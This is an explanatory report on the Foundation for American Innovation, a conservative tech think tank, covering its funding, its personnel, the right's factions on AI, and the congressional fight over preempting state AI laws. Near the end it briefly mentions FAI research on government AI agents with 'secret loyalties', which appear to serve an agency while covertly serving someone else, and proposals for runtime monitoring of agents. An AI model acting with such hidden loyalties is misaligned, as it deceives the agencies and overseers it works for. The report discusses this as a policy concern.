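# The Foundation for American Innovation and the Tech Right's Disputes over AI

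## What the Foundation for American Innovation is

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-of-center technology think tank in Washington, D.C. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 and took its present name in April 2023. Its staff write policy papers, advise Congress and federal agencies, file court briefs and train conservatives for policy jobs. Their subjects range from nuclear permits to Senate rules, but FAI is best known for its work on artificial intelligence.

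FAI belongs to the Tech right, the technologists, investors and policy people who back the American right and want it to favor building new technology. FAI also works with conservatives outside that camp, and its partners disagree with one another about AI. Accelerationists, including the investors at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), want companies to build AI fast under few AI-specific rules. Fortune (2025) reported that a16z supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Libertarians object to AI regulation because they favor economic liberty in general. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill for greater federal control of AI on those grounds in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026). National conservatives put nation, family and social order above free markets. Populists distrust large technology companies and speak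 for workers and parents against them. In Congress, populist Republicans and progressive Democrats both want to limit the pace of AI development, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026).

### From Lincoln Labs to FAI

The organization first went by the names Lincoln Labs and Lincoln Network, and it was small. ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, a database page built from nonprofit tax filings, lists its 2015 revenue as $566,305. Garrett Johnson, the executive director, and Aaron Ginn, the president, ran it through its early years. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the defense company Anduril, sat on the board from at least 2016 to 2022.

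Much of the group's early work had little to do with AI. It built software, including a school-choice site for parents, and sponsored a podcast, *The Realignment*, which started in 2019. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Realignment Live* says the hosts' theme was that Donald Trump's 2016 victory had reopened debate among conservatives about trade, foreign policy and economics. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists a February 2021 grant of $330,000 to expand the podcast. So the group was interested in the right's dispute over free markets some years before it had an AI program.

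Samuel Hammond, an economist who has been FAI's most prominent AI writer on staff, dates that program to April 2023, the month FAI took its new name, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, the November 2026 post in which he also renamed the program. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier. By July, FAI's work already included Senate testimony on AI and human rights, a formal comment to the Commerce Department on AI accountability and a San Francisco salon dinner on what AI means for civilization, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023). FAI's growing emphasis on AI also shows in Hammond's pay, which rose from $153,083 in 2023 to $255,126 in 2024, a few hundred dollars more than its chief executive earned.

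FAI's revenue reached $4.4 million in 2021, fell for two years, and recovered to $5.15 million in 2024. The group ran a deficit of about $414,000 in 2022, its last full year under the old name. In 2025 it took in around $20 million, according to preliminary, unaudited figures it published in *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). At that point it had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, who are outside experts holding an FAI title alongside other work.

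In March 2026 FAI launched a sister organization, FAI Action, to push for energy and AI policy. The two are separate legal entities because American tax law treats research and lobbying differently. FAI is a 501(c)(3), a public charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may lobby only as a limited part of its work and may not support or oppose candidates. Nonpartisan research, and testimony that a committee requests in writing, generally do not count as lobbying, so a think tank can work extensively on legislative issues and stay within the limit. FAI Action is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization. Its donors get no deduction, but it can lobby for its cause without limit and may do some campaign work if that is not its main activity.

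The lobbying on record so far is small and concerns energy. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog group, reports that FAI Action paid one firm $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to lobby Congress on permitting reform and federal support restrictions.

Under its "open voice policy", FAI lets staff endorse positions and disagree with one another in public, and it generally takes no position as an institution. An essay by Hammond is therefore evidence of his own views, not necessarily FAI's. Quarterly updates and official statements, most of them signed by the chief executive, come closer to an institutional view, but even these mostly report what individual fellows have argued.

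### Papers, briefs and dinners

Like other Washington think tanks, FAI mostly produces reports, op-eds, comments on proposed rules, and testimony. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Hammond told a House oversight subcommittee that the government must act quickly to monitor the capabilities of frontier AI (the most capable models at the time) and to secure computing resources.

FAI also takes part in lawsuits. In 2025 its general counsel, Tim Hwang, filed a brief in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case over the works that the AI company Anthropic used to train its models. He asked an appeals court to pause certification of the class of rightsholders, arguing that a class action on that scale could sound a "death knell" for the company. Early in 2026 Hwang and a colleague, Sam Roland, backed Anthropic again in its suit against the Department of War. According to the Foundation for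 American Innovation (2026), they argued that any American company deserves the fair process Congress established before the government excludes it from federal contracts on national security grounds. By the summer FAI had made this work a standing project, Frontier Legal Defense, which Hwang leads.

FAI also holds events, which have a reputation for being more fun than its rivals'. *Inc.* magazine titled its 2025 profile "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right". More than 500 people attended FAI's gala in November 2025. The speakers included the energy secretary, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, and the sponsors included several frontier AI companies. Smaller gatherings may matter more, though outsiders can't tell what effect they have. Early in 2026 FAI joined the Horizon Institute for Public Service and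 the Center for a New American Security in starting the AI Policy Leadership Network, which takes almost 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry through a series of off-the-record dinners and a trip to San Francisco.

The Foundation for American Innovation's convening sometimes leads to public statements. According to FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), three FAI figures led an open letter that quarter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. The letter argued that AI could make biological weapons easier to produce. The chief executives of major AI labs signed it.

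The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is FAI's main effort to supply people as well as ideas. The first round, in the summer of 2025, lasted six weeks and combined seminars and simulations with a weekend retreat. The second and third rounds ran part-time for eight weeks, each with 20 fellows from think tanks, government, industry and academia. In its update for the third quarter of 2025, FAI claimed that the program was "already bearing fruit", with two fellows taking AI roles at the White House. The claim is plausible but hard to assess, because FAI named neither the fellows nor their posts, and people who already work in conservative policy might well have got such jobs without a six-week course.

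### Ties to people in power

Michael Kratsios is the most senior government official with past ties to FAI. He was US chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and joined FAI's board in May 2023. FAI's tax filing for 2024 still listed him as a member, but he has since left. He now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president.

Dean Ball moved in the other direction, from Kratsios's office to FAI, which he joined as a senior fellow. The Berkman Klein Center's *Dean Woodley Ball* lists his earlier posts as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, and a policy fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. He was a senior policy advisor in Kratsios's office from April to August 2025, and the Revolving Door Project says Kratsios arranged the job. While there, he drafted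 much of the AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy, published on July 23, 2025. The Revolving Door Project calls him the plan's primary author, while his FAI colleagues call him a co-author.

Ball did not stay full-time for long. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, announced that he would start at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on July 6, 2026, and remain at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. The date matters when reading his work because he wrote as a think-tank scholar before it and has been an OpenAI employee with an FAI affiliation since.

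Others from FAI have also gone into government. According to the Revolving Door Project, as of mid-2026 former FAI fellow Alexei Bulazel was senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, and Jon Askonas, another former fellow, worked on the State Department's policy planning staff. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who had directed FAI's AI policy team that year, was advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models.

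FAI's president and chief executive, Zach Graves, comes from the libertarian side of the movement. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Zach Graves* (2026), he managed new media at the Cato Institute and then directed the technology program at the R Street Institute, both free-market think tanks. He was FAI's head of policy by 2019 and its executive director by 2022. He is also board treasurer of the Institute for Progress, another innovation think tank in Washington.

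These careers show that FAI has access, but its influence is harder to establish, and it credits itself generously. Its third-quarter update for 2025 listed the AI Action Plan among its successes, citing Hammond's observation that the plan reflected several recommendations from FAI staff, including tighter limits on chip exports and stronger oversight of frontier AI companies. The plan may have reflected them, but many groups had asked for some of the same things, and by the time FAI published that update, it employed one of the plan's authors. The update for the second quarter of 2026 has many similar entries, each pairing a government action with an earlier argument by an FAI scholar. Such matches could mean that FAI influenced the government, or that like-minded people in both places reached the same view.

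### Who pays

FAI does not have to publish its donors' names, but it does publish many of them. The foundations it lists span an unusually wide political range. The Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation are long-established conservative funders, and Stand Together Trust belongs to the network around the libertarian industrialist Charles Koch. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation usually lean left. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a $1.7 million grant in 2025 for a project on the future of the federal government. Some of FAI's largest gifts, including this one, have nothing to do with AI.

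The same page lists technology companies and investors that have been FAI "corporate supporters and event sponsors," including a16z, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Narya Capital, the venture firm that JD Vance co-founded. FAI gives no amounts or dates, so readers cannot tell which of them made large grants and which only bought a table at the gala. FAI attributes 31 percent of its funding to industry and venture capital, 56 percent to foundations and nonprofits and 13 percent to individuals. On revenue of about $20 million, the industry share would be roughly $6 million, more than FAI raised from all sources in 2024.

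FAI's funding from AI-safety donors, who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, is better documented. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to FAI in June 2023. It called its second an "exit grant", which Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* dates to July 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has backed FAI in every annual round since 2023.

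| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $552,500 | Policy work to improve AI safety |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $189,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $423,500 | Policy work to improve AI safety (exit grant) |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $518,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $777,000 | General support |
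| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,039,000 | General support |

That adds up to about $3.5 million. Of the 2026 sum, $785,000 came from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also funds Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, so FAI was receiving his money again, by another route, two years after the exit grant. Tallinn's 2026 grants also include $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, another conservative organization.

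FAI's AI-safety funding has grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of its revenue. If FAI received both 2024 grants within that year, they made up about 18 percent of its revenue. The 2025 grant made up about 4 percent. FAI was also slow to publicize these donors. On an older version of its donor page, with a 2025 copyright notice, FAI thanked Bradley, Scaife, Hewlett and "many others" but named no AI company or AI-safety funder, although the first safety grants were by then about two years old.

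Critics on the left focus on FAI's industry ties. In its profile of FAI, the Revolving Door Project describes the group as tied to the billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. It also notes that FAI took part in the AI working group of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term. FAI supports the "abundance agenda" (building more housing, energy and infrastructure by cutting procedural obstacles), which the Revolving Door Project treats as deregulation with a more appealing name. The profile gives no figure for any gift from Thiel or Musk, and neither man is on FAI's public donor list, though some individual donors chose to stay anonymous.

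FAI says its donors agree that innovation has outrun the institutions meant to govern it, and that their money reflects this agreement. It also refuses gifts from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to China, Russia and four other designated adversaries. That policy sets no limit on money from American AI companies, whose possible influence is the harder question. Anthropic appears on the list of supporters. FAI's lawyers have twice taken Anthropic's side in court, and in 2026 its experts worked with the company on a review of how Anthropic's models handle political conversation. None of this proves that a donor bought a position, and FAI staff have also called for closer oversight of the companies that help pay for the gala. But without the amounts and dates of the corporate gifts, outsiders can neither test nor dismiss the suspicion that a donor did.

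## Four views of AI on the American right

The groups that FAI works with often use the same words about AI to mean different things. Gage gives the example of "safety" in *The AI Factions*, a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute. According to the September 2026 edition, populist Trump supporters use the word to mean protecting children, while the Tech right takes it to mean "regulatory capture", in which big companies shape rules that keep small ones out. The groups also expect different things from AI and disagree about who should bear the consequences if it goes badly.

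### Accelerationists

Accelerationists worry first about the harm of delaying AI. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen argued that AI could improve nearly everything people do with their intelligence, including science, medicine and teaching. If he is right, slowing AI also harms people, such as patients who die before a treatment arrives, though they are harder to count than the victims of an accident.

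Andreessen opposed new rules partly to protect competition. Licensing and reporting rules cost a ten-person startup far more, relative to its size, than they cost Google. He therefore expected big AI companies to welcome strict rules, and urged the government not to shelter them from competitors this way. He also thought the greatest danger was that China would lead in AI and spread its use for authoritarian control, so an American slowdown would help nobody if China kept going.

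The case had barely changed by November 2026, when Gage summed up the beliefs of Leading the Future, a political spending network that a16z's founders help fund: AI means abundance, while regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. The network's other large donors make the point about incumbents less convincing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave the network $25 million, and OpenAI is not a small company that strict rules would shut out.

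Accelerationists disagree about the role of the state. In a February 2025 talk in Washington, Katherine Boyle, a partner at a16z, proposed an alliance of technologists and families against uncontrolled government power. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, an essay in The New Atlantis, Ehrett (2026) recounts her argument that technology could help parents work from home, make education cheaper and give every child an endlessly patient tutor. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the data company Palantir instead want the industry to work closely with the government, including on defense and medical research.

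Technologists also disagree about how fast to develop AI. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Palantir executives instead amplified President Trump's message that AI risk is a hoax.

### Libertarians

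Libertarians reach similar conclusions from a principle that long predates ChatGPT. Adam Thierer, who worked at the Mercatus Center before he joined R Street, calls it "permissionless innovation". People should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why. One argument for it is that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general technology, so an agency that must approve each use in advance will block good ones along with bad, and nobody will learn what benefits were lost.

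When AI causes harm, libertarians would rely first on existing law. A lender that turns away applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer model made the decision. Fraud and product liability laws work the same way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has likewise argued for regulating harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, attributes much of the opposition to temperament. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) traces calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with market capitalism. He finds that aversion across the political spectrum, including in the abundance movement, to which FAI belongs.

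Libertarians and accelerationists can disagree over government use of AI. In August 2026 Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026).

Under existing law, courts mostly act after the damage is done, which is little use if the damage is a pandemic. Many losses also involve no illegal act; a worker whose job disappears, for example, usually has nobody to sue.

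### National conservatives and populists

National conservatives and populists center their case on that worker. Ehrett argues that people need work that can support a family and give them dignity and purpose, so a life of leisure on government payments would not replace it. The payments would also come too late, because a single mother who loses her call-center job cannot wait for a basic income that might arrive around 2040.

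*How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) describes a camp of "Skeptics", mostly from the religious and populist right, who fear that AI will reorganize the economy around Big Tech and give a small, unaccountable elite vast control. Senator Josh Hawley made this argument in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, as WORLD reported in *The right's looming war over AI*. He said America was founded on the worth and liberty of the common man, and contrasted that idea with Silicon Valley's transhumanism, the ambition to surpass human limits through technology. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, told Blaze Media that AI is "the central issue of our time".

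The Institute for Family Studies is mainly concerned with the home. Michael Toscano of the institute and Jon Askonas of FAI argued in a 2025 report that conservatives cannot restore the family without a full theory of technological change. They reason that a phone or a chatbot changes how a household lives even if nobody misuses it, so punishing misuse is not enough. In March 2026 the institute joined the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI.

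The most active populist group in 2026 was Humans First, chaired by Amy Kremer, an early leader of the Tea Party movement. In May it organized a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. In Bannon's summary, the government must test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). Toscano also signed (The Decoder, *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*). The group then planned protests against data centers in at least 13 places for July 18. Kremer compared the gap between elites and the conservative base to the one that produced the Tea Party (Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026).

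In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The visa restrictions tie AI to an older populist grievance, that technology companies bring in foreign workers to undercut Americans. The platform is less hostile to technology than the protests might suggest. On its data-center campaign page, Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" and opposes a national moratorium on data centers, but defends each community's right to fight for a fair deal.

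Some on the right doubt that Humans First is really a conservative movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* connects the campaign to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about catastrophic AI risk. It also quotes the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, complaining that the movement hires Republicans as "cover". FAI could face a similar complaint because donors from the same circles have funded it. Such complaints would not show that either group's arguments are wrong.

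Populists and national conservatives do not agree on a remedy either. Nicastro finds the Skeptics' proposals vague, especially on jobs, where the obvious measures make Republicans uncomfortable. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants the United States to beat China in AI, but its *America First AI Agenda* warns against copying Chinese censorship and surveillance, and puts Americans' interests ahead of Big Tech's. Oren Cass, who founded American Compass to push conservatives toward industrial policy and higher wages, has long been less worried about automation than Bannon is. In his 2018 book *The Once and Future Worker*, he treated rising productivity as a source of better pay.

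The groups are hard to classify. Nicastro describes the Alliance for a Better Future as socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers to represent the Skeptics, but Gage calls it a pro-AI group and lists it as an ally of the a16z-funded network.

### Hammond's counter-elite

Samuel Hammond thinks technologists and populists can govern together. He made the argument in "A Rising Counter-Elite", which City Journal (2024) published after Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate and before the November election. Vance came from a poor Ohio family and had worked in venture capital with Peter Thiel, the technology investor. Hammond saw him as a model for the alliance.

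Hammond describes the alliance as starting from shared opposition to the established media, the universities and the federal bureaucracy, which technologists and ordinary Trump voters both believe are broken. Populists can win elections, but the right has too few people who know how to run an agency, partly because educated professionals have moved left. The technology industry has plenty of capable people who are used to building organizations from nothing. Hammond borrowed a distinction from the writer Michael Lind, who said that a counterculture opposes the establishment while a counter-establishment wants to replace it. Hammond thought populists needed the technologists to become a counter-establishment.

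His main example is Balaji Srinivasan, a biotech founder and cryptocurrency advocate whom Trump's team considered to head the Food and Drug Administration in early 2017. The FDA approves drugs before sale, based on trials that measure average effects across thousands of people. Srinivasan objected that an average can hide a large benefit to patients with a particular genetic profile. He wanted a parallel system that would track drugs already in use and apply Bayesian statistics to update estimates of how well they work as new evidence arrives.

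Hammond believed that an FDA under Srinivasan would have saved many lives during the Covid pandemic. He noted that the agency repeatedly blocked cheap rapid tests, and cited calculations that getting vaccines to nursing homes ten weeks earlier would have saved more than 40,000 people. The argument is stronger for tests than for vaccines, because clinical trials took most of the time before the first public vaccinations and a quicker final review would have saved only weeks. Gaining ten weeks would probably also have required "challenge trials", which deliberately infect volunteers. Srinivasan and others in the industry supported such trials.

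Srinivasan's withdrawal suggests that the alliance could be hard to hold together. He withdrew a week into Trump's presidency to protest the ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. A policy that appealed to populists had driven away the kind of technologist Hammond wanted to recruit. Srinivasan later moved to Singapore, and he promotes "network states", online communities that would let people opt out of existing nations. Nationalists are unlikely to welcome that idea. Hammond also wrote much more about what technologists could do for the government than about what working-class voters would get from them.

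### Vance between the camps

Vance tried to answer that question in March 2025 at a16z's American Dynamism Summit. In the speech, which NOTUS covered in *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*, he asked his friends in both camps to blame globalization, not innovation, for what had gone wrong.

Hammond had blamed failing institutions, while Vance blamed cheap labor, both overseas and imported. He argued that a company that can hire cheaply has less reason to buy better machines. If the government cuts off the cheap labor, the company has to invest, which gives inventors customers and lets each worker produce more, so wages can rise. In his view, limiting immigration and bringing factories home therefore help technologists as well as workers. Vance also complained, as his hosts did, that America had overregulated its industries.

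The reasoning works best for tools that help a worker do more. An AI system that does the whole job is closer to the cheap labor Vance was complaining about, since it lets the employer do without the worker. Vance addressed this point in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, giving the example of bank tellers, whose work changed but did not vanish when cash machines arrived. That example is reassuring only if AI also leaves people enough other work to do. Vance said he worried more about AI's effect on relationships between people than on jobs, and he questioned whether America could safely pause if China did not.

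His speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 had leaned further toward the accelerationists, warning that excessive regulation could stifle the industry. UnHerd (2025) called his position a "tightrope" between deregulation for potential technology donors and a promised "seat at the table" for workers whose labor might not be needed in the future.

The debate has changed since those speeches. According to the Civitas Institute, until May 2026 it was between accelerationists and people who wanted extensive testing before release. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice presidents seldom contradict presidents in public, so Trump's statement is a better guide to Vance's official position than to what Vance himself thinks. Founding Fuel's *Who Will Win the MAGA Crown?* places Vance among "nationalist-pragmatists", between the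 accelerationists and the skeptics, but Vance did not choose that label.

The links to Vance that FAI has publicized are modest. After the 2024 election, FAI published a list of its work on the new Silicon Valley right. It included Hammond's essay, an interview with Vance on *The Realignment*, a podcast FAI sponsors, and an episode about Vance's nomination on FAI's own podcast, *The Dynamist*. The listed guests on that episode were Cass, Askonas and the *Realignment* host Marshall Kosloff. FAI also lists Narya Capital, the firm Vance co-founded, as a supporter. Former FAI people have worked in the White House and the State Department, but their known posts were not on Vance's staff. These links show that FAI took an early interest in Vance, but not that he takes its advice.

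### Two joint projects

FAI's work with other organizations has produced more. Askonas helped launch A Future for the Family in early 2025 to develop a pro-family technology agenda for the right. Its partners were the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, all socially conservative. According to FAI's update that spring, the first results included the report by Askonas and Toscano, a statement of principles in the religious journal *First Things*, and a conference on conservative technology policy. Askonas spoke there on a panel called "Progress for Whom?"

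The other project, the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, concerned factories and laboratories more than households. Published in 2025, it collects detailed proposals on industrial power, national security and frontier innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation produced it with American Compass, the Institute for Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. Populists and technologists can both support a new factory without giving up much, populists for the jobs and technologists for what it makes.

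The family project is harder to sustain because protecting home life may mean restricting what technology companies can sell. None of its listed partners was a technology company or an investor. The project brought FAI closer to social conservatives, but it did not test whether the industry would accept their terms.

FAI's work in Utah fits the same pattern. In the spring of 2025 FAI, which wants more power plants, said that Governor Spencer Cox had drawn on its permitting playbook for an executive order. That spring Cox also signed a permitting bill that an FAI scholar had testified for. Although Cox and FAI agreed on permitting, by August 2026 Nicastro was listing him among the prominent Republicans voicing the Skeptics' concerns about AI.

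This range makes FAI hard to place among the six factions in Gage's guide. "Tech Right" describes its origins and many of its allies. But much of its work resembles that of another faction, the "Pragmatists", who Gage says shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. The family project would put some of FAI's staff closer to the populists.

### Ehrett's objection

Ehrett thinks the alliance was bound to fail and was already over by June 2026. *The New Atlantis*, which published his essay, co-hosted the 2025 conference where FAI staff discussed how technology could serve the family.

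Ehrett's argument depends on what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision." A human being has one body and a limited life, and grows up in a particular family and place. Those limits help conservatives decide what technology is for, while Silicon Valley, in his account, treats them as obstacles. The two sides could ignore this difference when the fashionable technologies were virtual worlds and cryptocurrency, which never transformed society. AI makes it harder to ignore because if a machine can supply any knowledge or skill on demand, a young person has less reason to learn from an elder or spend years mastering a craft.

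Ehrett tells a story to show how much the two sides differ in practice. A prominent investor had told a meeting that AI would bring a flood of new small businesses. Ehrett followed him into the hallway and asked what kind. After a pause, the investor said he meant AI replacements for call centers.

*MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (Chronicles, 2025) had already described the partnership as expedient and full of volatile contradictions. Ehrett goes further and calls the collapse inevitable, but his evidence does not quite support that. He points to wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling and an administration that puts the industry's AI priorities first. These are defeats for social conservatives, but a simpler explanation could be that technology companies had more money and better access to the White House. If so, a different balance of power could produce a different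 bargain, even if the two sides never agreed about human nature.

Ehrett does not reject technology either. He thinks laws and customs can direct it toward good ends, such as curing cancer, and he regrets the loss of an alliance that might have done so. Askonas and Toscano took a similar approach in 2025, when they told conservatives to work out how technological change affects families before deciding what to build. The objection applies more strongly to Hammond's essay, because it relies on a common enemy and includes little about common ends. Once Trump's coalition held power, its members had to decide what to do with AI, and their shared dislike of the bureaucracy was no basis for that decision.

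By May 2026, Toscano had signed the Humans First letter. The White House preferred light regulation, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval of models.

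## Who should regulate AI, and how dangerous it is

The right's longest-running argument over AI rules is about preemption, which means overriding state AI laws with a federal one. California and New York already have laws on frontier AI companies, while Congress has mostly debated the issue. If Congress canceled those laws without writing its own, the companies would face few AI-specific rules anywhere in the country.

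### From moratorium to stalemate

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed it in the Senate and tied it to federal broadband money. Opponents included Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

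President Trump tried again in December with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband grants. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida pointed out. David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", tried to reassure conservatives by naming "four Cs" that a federal law should address: child safety, communities, creators and censorship.

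Samuel Hammond concluded from the moratorium fight that there should be no preemption without a national framework. He called this consensus "deviously simple" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), because people who accepted it could still disagree about everything the framework should contain.

Free-market groups instead wanted Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting framework. On January 28, 2026, more than 40 organizations signed a letter asking for this, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signers included Neil Chilson for the Abundance Institute, Adam Thierer for R Street, and the head of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the a16z-backed network Leading the Future. The letter's main economic argument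 applied Marc Andreessen's point about startups to the cost of complying with many different state laws.

FAI did not sign the letter, but that doesn't prove it objected, since it generally takes no position as an institution. The letter does conflict with Hammond's rule, because the signers would have suspended the state laws first and negotiated the federal ones later. Once the state laws were suspended, companies would have had less reason to accept a federal standard, and the letter did not say how long the "temporary" suspension would last. The signers answered that existing laws would still apply, and that Congress should not adopt permanent rules before anyone fully understands the technology.

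The White House published its own proposal in March, a four-page list of recommendations to Congress. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research center, notes that the proposal is not binding. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended it as a "term sheet", the outline of demands that parties exchange early in a business deal. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, went further and told Blackburn to abandon her own AI bill, which she had just said she was sticking with.

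Hammond liked much of the framework too. He praised its national age checks for AI services that children can use, which would let states keep their general child-safety laws. He also welcomed "regulatory sandboxes", which relax existing rules so that companies can try new services. Utah had used one to approve an AI service for renewing prescriptions. He thought the section on workers was the weakest, though he admitted good proposals were hard to find.

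His main complaint was that the White House framework left out transparency and safety testing for frontier AI companies and protection for whistleblowers, all common features of the laws in states like California and New York. He still called it "an immensely reasonable baseline" for Congress to improve.

A House draft filled most of those gaps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft, called the Great American AI Act, for comment on June 4. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it included rules on transparency, safety-incident reports and whistleblowers, and gave a role to "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that would check developers' work. Dean Ball had proposed something similar in early 2025, when he suggested that government-licensed private bodies certify developers,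 who would in return get protection from some lawsuits. Like Hammond's bargain, the House draft combined federal rules with a limit on state ones. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House had the opposite concern and was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI that grew out of the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)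 lists it as pending in committee.

Cruz, who had championed the moratorium a year earlier, was meanwhile negotiating a tougher bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would make developers design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

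The talks had stalled by September 29, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026) first reported this in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but does not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted those laws.

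### How seriously FAI takes the risk

Hammond wants federal rules partly because he expects AI to become much more powerful. In his *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* to a House subcommittee in late 2023, he described his subject as AI's "second order effects" on institutions. By 2025 he was urging Congress to monitor what frontier models could do. In March 2026 he wrote that AI posed "bona fide risks to U.S. national security", above all in cyberattacks and biology. He thought the federal government was best placed to handle those threats, but only if Congress funded enough technical experts at places like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

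Other FAI staff have worked on more specific measures for AI agents, systems that take actions such as running programs instead of only answering questions. The foundation says Blaine Dillingham, Daniel King and Soham Mehta sent the center two proposals early in 2026. One was a standard framework for giving users different levels of access to advanced cyber capabilities. For example, a hospital's security team might use a powerful bug-finding model that an anonymous customer could not. The other was a technical design for monitoring agents as they run, intervening when something goes wrong, and reporting incidents.

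Neither proposal would make companies wait for government approval before releasing a model. However, the access framework can do little once anyone can download an equally capable model.

In November 2026, FAI renamed its AI policy program "Super Intelligence Policy". This is the clearest signal of FAI's own view, because the name was an institutional decision rather than a fellow's essay. Hammond, who directs the program, uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people at every mental task. He thinks today's frontier models already qualify by any commonsense definition. His team studies dangers such as government AI agents with "secret loyalties", which appear to work for an agency while serving somebody else.

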